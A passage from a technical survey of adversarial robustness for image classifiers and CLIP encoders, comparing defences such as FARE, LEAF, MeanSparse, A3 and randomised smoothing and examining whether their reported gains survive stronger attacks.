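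Replacing the weights made the models worse at some tasks, and the averages partly hide how much. LLaVA's score on a test of recognizing whether an object is in a picture fell from 84.5 to 76.3 with FARE trained at 4/255, and to 80.8 with the milder version. Across 13 zero-shot classification tasks, the 4/255 encoder's mean clean accuracy fell from 73.1 to 61.1 percent, but on satellite images it fell from 62.6 to 18.3 percent. The fine-tuning used only ImageNet photographs, which may be why accuracy fell so much on such different pictures.

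These experiments used open models from 2023 with a frozen image encoder. Many later models also train the encoder. Schlarmann and colleagues suggest applying FARE after that training, but they didn't test it.

### Hardening the text encoder

CLIP's text encoder is also part of many systems, including programs that generate images from descriptions. Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness in Both Domains*, used FARE's loss to harden it. Their method, LEAF, keeps the new encoder's embedding of an altered sentence close to the original encoder's embedding of the unaltered one. Pixel distances don't apply to text, so the alterations are limited by the number of characters inserted, deleted or replaced.

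The search can't follow a gradient through letters as it can through pixels, so LEAF tries a fixed number of random positions in the sentence, keeps the one that raises the loss most, and then tries random characters there. With 50 candidates at each stage, attacking a batch of 128 sentences took about three seconds. The strong attack the researchers used for testing took about two minutes. Training against either attack gave almost the same robustness.

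CLIP can sort news items by topic the same way it sorts pictures. LEAF training raised its accuracy under the stronger attack from 44.5 to 63.3 percent when the attacker could make one edit. The LEAF-trained encoder was also more accurate than the original at up to five edits, although it had trained on only one.

Training on random edits, without searching for the worst one, gave a little over half of the improvement, whereas training on random noise barely helped for images. This is probably because there are far fewer ways to make one edit to a sentence than to change thousands of pixels, so random choices come close to the worst case more often.

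A single edit can also turn one word into another, and an encoder that learns to ignore such edits becomes worse at telling those words apart. Allowing these edits in training lowered CLIP's clean accuracy on ImageNet to 65.5 percent, from 74.7 percent with FARE alone. Excluding edits that create a different English word avoided most of this loss. Each hardened encoder protects only its own input, and only models with both resisted attacks on both images and text.

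### Training on captions instead of class names

FARE and TeCoA both fine-tune on ImageNet. Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, argue that this is too far from the way CLIP originally learned. Their method, AdvFLYP, fine-tunes on a million captioned web images with CLIP's original kind of loss, which trains the model to match each altered image to its own caption better than to the other captions in the batch. Two more loss terms limit how far the encoder drifts. One compares embeddings and mainly preserves accuracy on unaltered images, while the other compares the probabilities of matching each caption and mainly helps under attack.

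On 14 classification tasks, AdvFLYP with both terms averaged 37.7 percent accuracy under AutoAttack at 1/255 and 55.8 percent on clean images. TeCoA averaged 32.2 and 51.4 percent. The original encoder averaged 62.0 percent on clean images and almost zero under attack.

Xing and colleagues also compared tuning different parts of CLIP and found that tuning only the image encoder worked best. When they tuned the text encoder as well, accuracy under attack fell from 37.7 to 33.9 percent and clean accuracy fell by two points. Tuning everything was no better. They suspect that tuning the text encoder only distorts it, since the attacks in this training alter only images. This is compatible with LEAF, which trains the text encoder separately, on altered text and towards a fixed target.

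The same experiments include an independent test of FARE. Schlarmann and colleagues had tested zero-shot classification with only the first two attacks in AutoAttack. Both use gradients, so the tests could have missed gradient masking. Xing and colleagues trained their own version of FARE and measured 21.9 percent accuracy under projected gradient descent and 21.0 percent under AutoAttack. The small gap is some evidence against masking.

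TGA-ZSR, another method in the comparison, uses text to guide the model's attention to the right part of an image. It had a much larger gap, keeping 37.9 percent under projected gradient descent, more than any other earlier method, but 0.07 percent under AutoAttack, no better than the undefended encoder. Gradient masking would produce such a pattern, although Xing and colleagues got this result from a version they trained themselves.

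Xing and colleagues' ranking of FARE is less convincing. Schlarmann and colleagues also trained a FARE encoder of this size at 1/255 and reported 38.0 percent accuracy under attack, far above the 21.0 percent that Xing and colleagues reported for their own FARE encoder. The two groups' test tasks only partly overlap, and one group used ten steps to search for attacks during training while the other used two. If Schlarmann and colleagues' figures are right, FARE is roughly level with AdvFLYP under attack and loses less clean accuracy.

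### Outside the training budget

The next table gives average zero-shot accuracy at several budgets. FARE's averages cover 13 tasks and AdvFLYP's cover 14, so the table is better for seeing how each encoder's accuracy falls as the budget grows than for ranking the methods.

| Encoder | Training budget | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FARE, smaller CLIP | 1/255 | 60.5% | 38.0% | 20.1% | 2.9% |
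| AdvFLYP, smaller CLIP | 1/255 | 55.8% | 37.7% | 20.4% | 4.0% |
| FARE, larger CLIP | 2/255 | 67.0% | – | 43.1% | 20.5% |
| FARE, larger CLIP | 4/255 | 61.1% | – | 45.9% | 32.4% |

When an attacker changes images by twice the amount used in training, accuracy falls by roughly half, and at four times that amount it is almost zero. Training against larger changes helps, but it lowers the larger model's accuracy on unaltered images by about six points. The model's owner therefore has to guess how much an attacker will change an image.

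All four encoders were trained against $\ell_\infty$ changes, and the table covers only those. A conspicuous sticker over part of a picture exceeds the budget because it changes a few pixels by far more than 4/255.

### Averaging and adding weights

If somebody else has already done the robust training, an owner may be able to borrow the result by arithmetic. The simplest version is the model soup, a weighted average of several networks' weights,

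$$\theta_{\text{soup}} = \sum_i \lambda_i\, \theta_i, \qquad \sum_i \lambda_i = 1.$$

The average is a single network, so it runs as fast as any one of its ingredients. In 2023 Francesco Croce and others made soups from classifiers that had been adversarially trained against changes measured in different norms. By adjusting the shares $\lambda_i$, they could trade robustness in one norm for robustness in another without training again. The ingredients must already be robust, so this method still requires adversarial training.

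Averaging works only if the networks are closely related. Two networks can compute the same function with their neurons in a different order, and averaging their weights then mixes unrelated neurons. Fine-tuning all the networks from one trained network usually prevents this. Cai, Zhang and Wang (2023), in *Robust Weight Signatures*, found that starting from identical random weights wasn't enough for their own weight arithmetic. It worked much better when they started from a network already trained on ImageNet (their usual choice) or on the clean images.

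They wanted to isolate the part of a weight change that makes a network robust, so that they could add it to other networks. From the shared starting weights $\theta_{\text{init}}$ they trained a standard network $\theta_{\text{std}}$ on clean images and another network $\theta_r^c$ on images with one kind of corruption $c$, such as fog or motion blur. The two training runs moved the weights by

$$v_{\text{base}} = \theta_{\text{std}} - \theta_{\text{init}}, \qquad v_c = \theta_r^c - \theta_{\text{init}}.$$

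Both movements include whatever the networks had to learn about the task itself. To remove that shared part, Cai and colleagues subtract the projection of $v_c$ on $v_{\text{base}}$ and call the remainder the robust weight signature:

$$\text{RWS}_c = v_c - P_{v_{\text{base}}}(v_c).$$

They then patch the standard network by adding the signature, multiplied by a strength $\alpha$ between 0 and 1:

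$$\theta_{\text{patch}}^c = \theta_{\text{std}} + \alpha\,\text{RWS}_c.$$

In a network with only two weights, if clean training moves them by $(4, 0)$ and training on foggy images moves them by $(3, 2)$, the projection is $(3, 0)$ and the signature is $(0, 2)$. Patching at full strength adds 2 to the second weight and doesn't change the first. The method assumes that task knowledge and robustness lie in nearly perpendicular directions, which Cai and colleagues call a somewhat gross assumption.

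It works fairly well for its intended purpose. The experiments used only the part of each signature in the network's first five layers, where most of the difference lay. For ResNet-50, a common architecture, on a reduced version of ImageNet, average accuracy over 19 severe corruptions rose from 29.7 to 52.8 percent, compared with 48.0 percent from ordinary training on all 19 corruptions. Signatures from one set of images also helped networks trained on another, with those from CIFAR-10 raising accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-100 images from 36.8 to 55.7 percent.

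But the comparison favours the patches, because Cai and colleagues assume that the operator always knows which corruption is present and adds the matching signature. The network trained on all 19 corruptions doesn't need to be told which one is present, and on CIFAR-10 it reached 84.3 percent, compared with 84.9 for the patches. The patches' main practical advantage on that dataset is therefore that the operator can remove them and get the original clean accuracy back.

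Cai and colleagues state that they address natural corruption, not adversarial attacks, and they left adversarial training out of their experiments. There is good reason not to extend their result to attacks. A car's sensors may detect fog, but an attacker doesn't reveal which kind of change they have chosen, and can pick one for which the operator has no patch. An attacker with white-box access can also compute gradients through the patched weights as easily as through the old ones. The idea might still work with a donor model trained on adversarial inputs instead of fog, but this would need to be tested under attack.

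### Editing a few layers

Model editing makes a narrow correction to a trained network, for example so that it recognizes vehicles on snow as well as it does on roads. Someone might correct a known weakness in the same way, but the correction may do harm elsewhere. Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Edit at your own risk*, measured this harm as the difference

$$\text{Acc}(f_{\text{edited}}, \tilde D) - \text{Acc}(f_{\text{orig}}, \tilde D),$$

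where $\tilde D$ is a set of test images that differ from the original training images, such as blurred photographs or drawings. A negative value means that the edit made the model less robust on its original task.

Editing two ImageNet classifiers and CLIP with several methods generally made the models less robust than the originals. The corrections also worked less well on corrupted versions of the images they were meant for. Methods that altered few parameters tended to do less harm. In one classifier, a tightly restricted change to a single layer preserved more accuracy on corrupted images than freer tuning of one layer did. The choice of layer also mattered. In CLIP, tuning some layers individually did more harm than tuning the whole model.

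Brown and colleagues reduced the damage by going only part of the way. With original weights $W$ and edited weights $W'$, they used

$$(1-\alpha)W + \alpha W'.$$

Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives the original model, and $\alpha = 1$ gives the fully edited one. In between, accuracy on the new task generally rose with $\alpha$ while accuracy on corrupted ImageNet pictures fell. The owner can choose a compromise without further training, but in these experiments usually no setting avoided the drop in accuracy on corrupted pictures.

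Like Cai and colleagues, they tested natural changes and ran no adversarial attacks. Their result is a reason to rerun attacks on a hardened encoder after any edit, but it doesn't show that editing would destroy the encoder's resistance. Adversarial fine-tuning can also lower accuracy under natural changes. FARE training at 4/255 reduced CLIP's accuracy from 87.9 to 80.2 percent on a collection of drawings, paintings and other renditions of ImageNet's classes, which Brown and colleagues also used.

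## Changing the architecture of a trained image classifier

A network's architecture is the series of operations it performs, and its weights are the learned numbers those operations use. For example, a unit that computes $\max(0, wx+b)$ with $w=2$ and $b=-1$ outputs 1 for an input of 1. Changing $w$ to 3 raises the output to 2 but leaves the architecture the same, because the unit still performs the same operations. Replacing $\max(0,\cdot)$ with the smooth curve $\ln(1+e^{(\cdot)})$ while keeping $w=2$ and $b=-1$ changes the architecture, and the output becomes about 1.31.

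Most such changes require retraining. The next layer learned its weights when this unit output 1, but it now receives 1.31. Differences like this can build up over dozens of layers and ruin the model's accuracy. Without retraining, an owner can only make changes that barely alter the internal values for ordinary images. More drastic changes, like the transformer that Tseng and colleagues tried in Go, require training a new model.

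### Smooth activation functions

A network passes the result of each layer's multiplications and additions through an activation function. The most common one, ReLU, is the $\max(0,\cdot)$ of the example, and its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. In 2020 Cihang Xie and others argued that this jump makes it harder to generate strong adversarial inputs during adversarial training, so the model trains on weaker ones. They replaced ReLU with smooth approximations, trained the networks adversarially and reported better robustness with no loss of accuracy. Smooth functions give an attacker more useful gradients, which is the opposite of gradient masking, and the model becomes more robust because it has trained against stronger attacks.

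Replacing ReLU with a smooth activation function seems to improve robustness only modestly. In *MeanSparse*, Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) adversarially trained ResNet-18, a fairly small network, on CIFAR-10 with several activation functions. Under AutoAttack's two versions of projected gradient descent, the ReLU network was 47.8 percent accurate. The networks with the smooth functions GELU and SiLU reached 49.1 and 48.5 percent, but the ELU network reached only 46.7 percent, even though ELU normally lacks ReLU's corner at zero too. The comparison appears to use one network per function, so chance may explain part of these differences.

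### MeanSparse

MeanSparse itself is a change that needs no retraining. It starts from a model that has already had adversarial training and leaves all the weights as they are. Each layer of a convolutional network produces a stack of grids called channels, and each channel records how strongly one learned pattern appears at each place in the image. The method has four steps:

1. Run the model once over the training images and measure, for every channel, the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the values about to enter the activation function.
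2. Choose one number $\alpha$ for the whole network and give each channel the threshold $\alpha\sigma$.
3. Put this operator in front of every activation function:

$$a_{\text{out}} = \begin{cases} \mu & \text{if } |a_{\text{in}}-\mu| \le \alpha\sigma,\\ a_{\text{in}} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

4. Try several values of $\alpha$ and keep the one that gives the highest robust accuracy without noticeably lowering clean accuracy.

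Suppose a channel has mean 0.2 and standard deviation 0.5, and $\alpha$ is 0.2. The threshold is then 0.1. The operator replaces a value of 0.27 with 0.2 because it lies within 0.1 of the mean, but leaves a value of 0.31 unchanged.

Amini and colleagues reason that values close to the mean are the most common and so carry little information about a particular image, while an attacker can still use small shifts among them. MeanSparse erases many tiny changes before they can add up as they did in the linear classifier described at the start. But it enlarges any change that crosses the edge of the band. If an attacker moves the value in the example from 0.27 to 0.31, a change of 0.04, the operator's output moves from 0.2 to 0.31, a change of 0.11. We therefore can't tell from the formula alone whether the operator helps.

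Under AutoAttack it does help. The table gives the most robust model that Amini and colleagues altered in each category.

| Test set and norm | Clean accuracy, before and after | AutoAttack accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ | 93.68%, 93.63% | 73.71%, 75.28% |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ | 95.54%, 95.49% | 84.97%, 87.28% |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$ | 75.22%, 75.17% | 42.67%, 44.78% |
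| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$ | 78.92%, 78.86% | 59.56%, 62.12% |

The model in the first row is the one Bartoldson and colleagues trained on 500 million samples. Measuring the means and standard deviations took less than two minutes for two other large CIFAR-10 networks, so a 1.6-point gain, if real, is remarkable for so little work. The four new robust accuracies match those of the leading models in Bunzel's 2026 comparison to one decimal place. MeanSparse probably produced all four leaders. If so, RobustBench's maintainers got the same results in their own runs.

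For one ImageNet model, setting $\alpha=0.25$ raised accuracy under a single gradient attack from 52.2 to 53.9 percent, but setting $\alpha=0.5$ lowered it to 43.1 percent and also reduced clean accuracy by almost 12 points.

### Does the zero gradient inflate the score?

The operator's output is constant inside the band, so its gradient there is zero. Amini and colleagues acknowledge that this masks gradients. Unlike the step function discussed earlier, though, MeanSparse changes what the network computes, so the zero gradient is correct inside the band. But the gradient doesn't reflect the jump in output at the band's edge. The higher score could therefore come partly from a real improvement and partly from errors that the attack failed to find.

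Amini and colleagues ran two tests of this on an adversarially trained ResNet-18 with $\alpha=0.2$:

| Attack | Original network | With MeanSparse |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack's two gradient searches | 49.12% | 50.37% |
| Square Attack (no gradients) | 57.37% | 60.30% |
| Ordinary 50-step search | 51.56% | 53.89% |
| The same search, adapted to MeanSparse | 51.56% | 53.56% |

The network with MeanSparse also did better against Square Attack, so gradient masking can't easily explain the whole gain. But Square Attack is the weakest attack in the table, and a defence that stops weak attacks may not stop stronger ones.

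The adapted search subtracts a penalty for changes to values that the operator would erase, which steers the attacker towards changes that get through. It lowered accuracy by only 0.3 points compared with the ordinary search. More importantly, it was weaker than AutoAttack's standard searches, which reduced the same network's accuracy to 50.37 percent, so it provides little evidence about the defence. The adapted search also still took its gradients through the operator. Athalye and colleagues would have used a smooth substitute for that step. The original network is an obvious choice, but Amini and colleagues don't report trying it.

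With MeanSparse, the leading ImageNet model kept 61.78 percent accuracy under an ordinary 50-step search and 62.12 percent under AutoAttack. This is odd because AutoAttack is supposed to be the stronger attack, and on the original model it was, by almost two points. If the 61.78 figure is right, the ImageNet record measured with AutoAttack is too high, and MeanSparse improved accuracy under the 50-step search by only 0.4 points. But the same table gives exactly 61.78 percent for a second ImageNet model, so the number may be a copying mistake.

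MeanSparse helps little without adversarial training. On an ordinarily trained ResNet-18, it raised accuracy from 49.1 to 52.1 percent at a budget of 1/255, but at 8/255 the attacker fooled the network on every image with or without MeanSparse.

### A3

In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026) add a small module, A3, near the end of the network to rescale its internal values. They train the module and network together, using adversarial training throughout, so A3 requires retraining, unlike MeanSparse.

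The module first uses a learned matrix to select a group of channels. Let $s_1$ be the total size of all the activations at that point and $s_2$ the total for the selected channels. It then computes

$$f = \frac{\ln(1+s_2)}{\ln(1+s_1)},$$

which lies between 0 and 1. To make a prediction, it multiplies the selected channels by $1-f$ and the others by $f$. If $s_1$ is 999 and $s_2$ is 99, for example, $f$ is two thirds, so the selected channels shrink to a third of their size and the others to two thirds.

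During training, the module also computes an amplified version to use as a bad example. This version multiplies the selected channels by $1+f$ and the others by $2-f$. One extra loss term penalizes the network when its attenuated output for an attacked image is worse than the amplified output. Another pulls the attenuated outputs for the attacked and clean images together and pushes them away from the amplified output.

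Gonçalves and colleagues tested A3 with two network architectures, three image datasets and three kinds of adversarial training. A3 raised accuracy under AutoAttack in all 18 combinations, by 0.9 to 4.3 points. After training the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, they also switched the module off and attacked the network again.

| Network | Clean | 20-step search | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training only | 85.04% | 49.12% | 44.28% |
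| Trained with A3, module switched off | 85.11% | 51.56% | 46.72% |
| Trained with A3, module on | 84.37% | 58.66% | 47.28% |

The full method gains 9.5 points against the 20-step search but only 3.0 against AutoAttack, a stronger attack. The network keeps 2.4 points of each gain with the module off, so that part comes from training with A3. Switching the module on adds 7.1 points against the 20-step search and less than 0.6 against AutoAttack. Most of the improvement against AutoAttack therefore comes from the weights, and the new architecture mainly seems to make a simple search less effective.

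Gonçalves and colleagues ran the usual checks for gradient masking. Accuracy fell as they gave the attack more steps or a larger budget, and Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, was less effective than the attacks that do. These results suggest that the defense doesn't rely on gradient masking, but they don't prove it, and none of the attacks was designed for A3.

### k-winners-take-all

Gonçalves and colleagues made their channel selection differentiable partly because of what had happened to an earlier design. *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All* (Xiao, Zhong and Zheng, 2019) replaced ReLU with a function that keeps the $k$ largest values in a layer and sets the rest to zero. If $k$ is 2 and a layer produces 0.9, 0.52, 0.50 and 0.1, only 0.9 and 0.52 pass through. If a tiny change to the image then raises the third value to 0.53, it passes instead of the second.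 The next layer has unrelated weights for those two positions, so its output jumps.

Xiao and colleagues introduced the jumps deliberately and wanted them so close together that an attacker following the gradient would cross one at almost every step. They argued that training still worked because a small change to the weights switches the winners for only a few training images at a time, so the average loss hardly changes.

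On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, they reported that the robust accuracy of an ordinarily trained network rose from 0 to 13.1 percent. With adversarial training, it rose from 43.6 percent for ReLU to about 50 percent. Tramèr and colleagues then reduced robust accuracy to 0 percent for the ordinarily trained network and 0.16 percent for the adversarially trained one.

Xiao and colleagues' original attacks took at most 40 steps and followed gradients that were valid only in a tiny region around each point. Tramèr and colleagues instead averaged the gradient over many random points near the image, which smoothed out the jumps and showed the general slope. The only black-box attacks Xiao and colleagues tried were transferred from other networks. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) calls this transfer test weak and notes that it was not adaptive. According to Tramèr and colleagues, even the best transfer attacks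 usually succeed less than half the time, so they can seldom disprove a claim of 50 percent robustness or less.

The fall from 50 to 0.16 percent suggests that the new activation function cancelled the benefit of adversarial training, because its jumps hid the worst input changes from the defender's search as well as from the attacker's.

### Adjusting the input at test time

Some defences run an optimization each time they classify an image. Most of these alter the image to remove whatever an attacker may have added, and others adjust the network's internal values. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, re-tested nine of them on CIFAR-10. The table gives robust accuracy at a budget of 8/255, or 2/255 in the last row. The first five defences were built on already robust models.

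| What the defence adjusts | Model without it | With it, first reported | With it, re-tested | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 66.6% | 79.2% | 66.6% | 8 times |
| Input | 63.0% | 65.7% | 61.0% | 46 times |
| Input | 59.4% | 63.8% | 58.4% | 407 times |
| Internal values | 53.9% | 57.8% | 52.2% | 2 times |
| Input | 49.3% | 52.7% | 43.8% | 40 times |
| Input | 7.7% | 65.1% | 12.6% | 4 times |
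| Input | 0.0% | 69.7% | 33.7% | 176 times |
| Input | 0.0% | 51.0% | 3.7% | 518 times |
| Internal values | 0.0% | 34.5% | 5.6% | 59 times |

None of the five robust models ended up better, and four became worse. The four models outside this group kept some improvement. The largest improvement, from 0 to 33.7 percent, is substantial, but adversarial training gives better results without making every classification 176 times slower.

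The first figures were too high because an attack has to backpropagate through the whole optimization. Between them, the nine defences obfuscated gradients in all three ways described earlier, and AutoAttack wasn't designed for this.

The cause was simpler for the defence in the fourth row. Its inventors had used AutoAttack to make adversarial images for the undefended model, then tested the defended model on them. But AutoAttack returns the original image whenever it fails to fool the model, and the undefended model was already robust, so most of the "adversarial" images were unaltered. When Croce and colleagues repeated the test, the defended model scored 60.9 percent. The score fell to 52.2 percent when they instead used the most damaging version of every image, whether or not it had fooled the undefended model.

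### Ensemble Everything Everywhere

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, proposed a classifier that looks at an image in many ways at once. It makes copies at several resolutions, adds random noise to them and feeds the whole stack into one network. A small classifier at each of several layers scores the classes. The network then combines the scores using a rule called CrossMax:

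1. Subtract each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores, so that every layer's favourite class has a score of 0.
2. For each class, subtract the highest score that any layer now gives it.
3. Take the third-highest of the resulting scores for each class.

The rule makes it hard for one fooled layer to determine the classifier's output. The method requires training but not adversarial training, and it runs the network only once per image, whereas randomised smoothing may average a thousand runs with added noise.

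When an attacker started from a blank picture and changed it without limit to make the network classify it as a cat, the picture began to look like a cat. This was also an unusual argument for the design, because robust models often behave this way and it suggested that the attack was getting useful gradients.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the model with Fort and Lakshminarayanan's original code. Under AutoAttack, it kept 61.8 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 47.9 percent on CIFAR-100, but attacks that Zhang's group designed reduced these figures to 10.9 and 13.6 percent. The group used 100 test images and repeated each attack ten times because the model's outputs vary. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had also reported somewhat better results for larger models and for models that combined the defense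 with adversarial training, but they had not released those models, so Zhang's group did not test them.

The first figures were too high because the random noise made each gradient unreliable and CrossMax hid much of the useful gradient that remained. Averaging the gradients over many random draws dealt with the noise. To get round CrossMax, Zhang and colleagues prepared their images against a version of the network that averaged the layers' scores instead, and those images also fooled the real network. The cat pictures were misleading because gradients that produce recognizable pictures when the changes are large can still fail to reveal the small changes that cause errors.

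They also tested whether the original evaluation could have found errors. They rebuilt the last layer so that every image was certain to have an adversarial version close by, then ran the original attack on the altered model. The attack found one for only 60 percent of the images. This test directly checks the second premise in the argument from failed attacks, and a team can run it before publishing a defence.

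The attackers also made a mistake, which Fort discovered. In the first version of their report, the attack ran in several stages and reset the budget at each one, so the total change could be up to ten times larger than allowed. The figures above come from the corrected version, in which a separate program checks the finished images.

### Do small gains last?

These cases might suggest that a large gain on an ordinary model is suspicious and that a small gain on an adversarially trained one is probably real. The first conclusion holds up fairly well. Six of the designs were claimed to make a model with little or no robustness much harder to fool, and each lost more than half of its claimed gain, though one still kept 33.7 percent accuracy.

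All five test-time defences built on robust models had claimed gains, four of them of less than five points, but all of these gains disappeared on re-testing. So did the six or seven points that k-winners-take-all seemed to add to adversarial training. A small gain is in one respect easier to get by mistake, because an attack needs to miss only two more images in a hundred on the altered model than on the original to produce a gain the size of MeanSparse's. People tend to re-test defences they already doubt, so these six failures don't give a failure rate for all such methods. But the evidence for the gains of MeanSparse and A3 comes from AutoAttack and their inventors' own tests, and at least one of the failed defences had also done well under AutoAttack.

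The gains from smooth activation functions are just as small but somewhat more trustworthy, because these functions improve the attacker's gradients instead of degrading them.

Starting from an adversarially trained model limits the damage if the new part fails. In the re-tests by Croce and colleagues, the five robust models scored at most 5.5 points lower with a test-time defence than without one. k-winners-take-all did far more harm because it was present during adversarial training and interfered with it. MeanSparse is added after training, so even if a better attack removed its whole gain, most of the original model's robustness would probably remain. A3 is also present during training, but with the module switched off the network is a standard ResNet-18 that still has 46.7 percent accuracy under AutoAttack. An owner who distrusts the module could switch it off and keep 2.4 of the 3.0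 points.

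## Proofs of robustness for a model whose weights stay fixed

A better attack could still erase the small gains of MeanSparse and A3. A certificate removes that risk for a stated budget, because it is a proof that no change within the budget alters the model's answer. For a classifier $f$, an input $x$ and a budget $r$, it establishes that

$$f(x') = f(x) \quad\text{for every } x' \text{ with } \|x'-x\|_2 \le r.$$

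The proof covers every permitted change to the input, so an adaptive attacker gains nothing by knowing the defence. The conclusion also doesn't depend on how well anyone searched for errors, but it holds only if the proof is valid and the attacker makes only permitted changes.

Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that have a certificate and that the model classifies correctly. The label must be correct because a certificate guarantees only that it stays the same. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020), for example, certifies regions around adversarial inputs where the model gives the same wrong label throughout. Certified accuracy is a lower bound on true robust accuracy, and accuracy under attack is an upper bound. An input without a certificate may still be robust, since most methods can't certify every robust input.

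The operator usually sees an image only after an attacker may have altered it, but the certificate still helps, as Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) explain in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*. If the received image is certified at radius $r$ and the attacker changed it by no more than $r$, the original lies inside the certified region and gets the same label. The operator can use certified answers and withhold the rest.

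### Randomised smoothing

Many proof methods work through a network layer by layer, so they depend on its architecture and have trouble with large networks. Randomised smoothing needs only the classifier's answers. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the guarantee that most later work uses. The procedure has three steps:

1. Make many copies of the image and add fresh Gaussian noise to every pixel value of each copy.
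2. Classify each copy with the existing model, called the base classifier.
3. Return the most common label.

The certificate applies to this majority vote and not to the base classifier alone. It guarantees the same label for every change shorter than

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. $p_A$ is the probability that the base classifier gives a noisy copy the most common label, and $p_B$ is the probability of the runner-up. $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the number that a standard normal variable falls below with probability $p$. With $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.99$ and $p_B = 0.01$, the two values of $\Phi^{-1}$ are 2.326 and −2.326, so

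$$R = 0.25 \times 4.652 \approx 1.16$$

in Euclidean distance. For scale, Cohen and colleagues note that a distance of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel by 255, or a thousand pixels by 8.

The guarantee works because moving the image also moves the whole cloud of noisy copies around it, and for a short move the old and new clouds overlap heavily. The base classifier's answers on the old cloud therefore limit how different its answers on the new one can be. Cohen and colleagues show that in the worst case, the base classifier has a flat decision boundary at right angles to the attacker's change. Even then, if the attacker moves the image by a distance $d$, the probability of the original label is still at least

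$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{d}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. In the example, this is 0.91 for a move of 0.5 and 0.63 for a move of 1.0. It reaches one half at 1.16, where another label could win.

The proof assumes nothing about the base classifier, and the radius is the largest that can be proved from $p_A$ and $p_B$ alone. The noise is far larger than the changes it protects against. On a 224-by-224-pixel ImageNet picture, noise with $\sigma = 0.5$ typically has a length of about 194, compared with a certified radius of 1.16.

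The noise also makes gradients unreliable, but that can't inflate certified accuracy, because the figure doesn't come from an attack.

### From samples to a confidence statement

Nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly for a deep network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling. They first classify 100 noisy copies of the image to pick the label that is probably the most common. They then classify 100,000 new copies and count how often that label appears. From the count they calculate a lower confidence limit for $p_A$, and they take $p_B$ to be at most one minus that limit. They set the confidence level so that, for each image, the chance of returning a radius that is too large is at most 0.1 percent.

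Even if all $n$ copies get the same label, the lower bound on $p_A$ is only $0.001^{1/n}$, so the number of copies limits the certified radius. With $\sigma = 0.5$, the largest possible radius is about 0.75 for 100 copies, 1.60 for 10,000 and 1.91 for 100,000. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 copies takes ten times as much computation and adds only about 0.3 to the radius.

An operator who needs a prediction but not a certificate can take the vote over fewer copies. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify an image, but only 0.15 seconds to take a vote over 100 copies. The procedure abstains if the vote is too close, which happened on 12 percent of ordinary images with 100 copies and 1 percent with 10,000. An attacker can exploit this by moving an image almost to the certified radius, where the vote may be nearly tied and the procedure often abstains.

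Fresh noise also gives the attacker repeated chances. If each vote can return a wrong label with probability 0.001, the chance that at least one of a thousand attempts succeeds can be up to 63 percent. The operator can set a much smaller failure probability, and in these experiments certified accuracy was not very sensitive to that setting.

### A denoiser in front of an unchanged classifier

The formula holds for any base classifier, but it gives a useful radius only if the classifier recognizes very noisy images, which ordinary classifiers don't. Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy images, but an owner who wants to keep the weights fixed can't do that.

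*Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020) instead puts a second network in front of the classifier to remove the Gaussian noise that the operator added. The denoiser and the old classifier together become the new base classifier, so the same proof applies. The denoiser does not have to remove the adversarial change itself, as denoisers had to in earlier defences that attackers broke.

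A denoiser placed in front of a fixed classifier can be trained to reproduce the clean image, or to make the classifier give the noisy image the label it gave the clean one. The second method needs gradients from the classifier, which can be taken from substitute classifiers when only black-box access is available. At radius 0.5 on ImageNet, an unaltered ResNet-50 had 4 percent certified accuracy. A denoiser raised this to 33 percent with white-box access and 31 percent with black-box access, compared with 52 percent for a network trained on noise from the start. Denoisers have also been placed in front of four commercial image-labelling services, including Google's and Amazon's.

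Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, removed the need to train a denoiser. Diffusion models, which generate pictures, learn to recover an image $x$ from mixtures of the form

$$x_t = \sqrt{a_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-a_t}\,z,$$

where $z$ is standard Gaussian noise and $a_t$ falls as the step number $t$ rises. To match noise of size $\sigma$, the operator finds the step at which $(1-a_t)/a_t = \sigma^2$, multiplies the noisy image by $\sqrt{a_t}$ and asks the diffusion model for its best guess at the clean image. On the model's own pixel scale, $\sigma = 0.5$ corresponds to $a_t = 0.8$.

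Denoising the picture in a single step gave better accuracy than the usual series of small steps. Carlini and colleagues suspect that each further step adds new noise and destroys information about the picture. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) also found that the variance from extra steps lowered clean accuracy.

Carlini and colleagues certified 71.1 percent of ImageNet images at radius 0.5 using a public diffusion model and a public classifier. The best earlier figure was 57 percent, from networks trained for the purpose. Smoothing lowered the classifier's clean accuracy from 88.6 to 82.8 percent.

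### Accuracy and cost in 2025 and 2026

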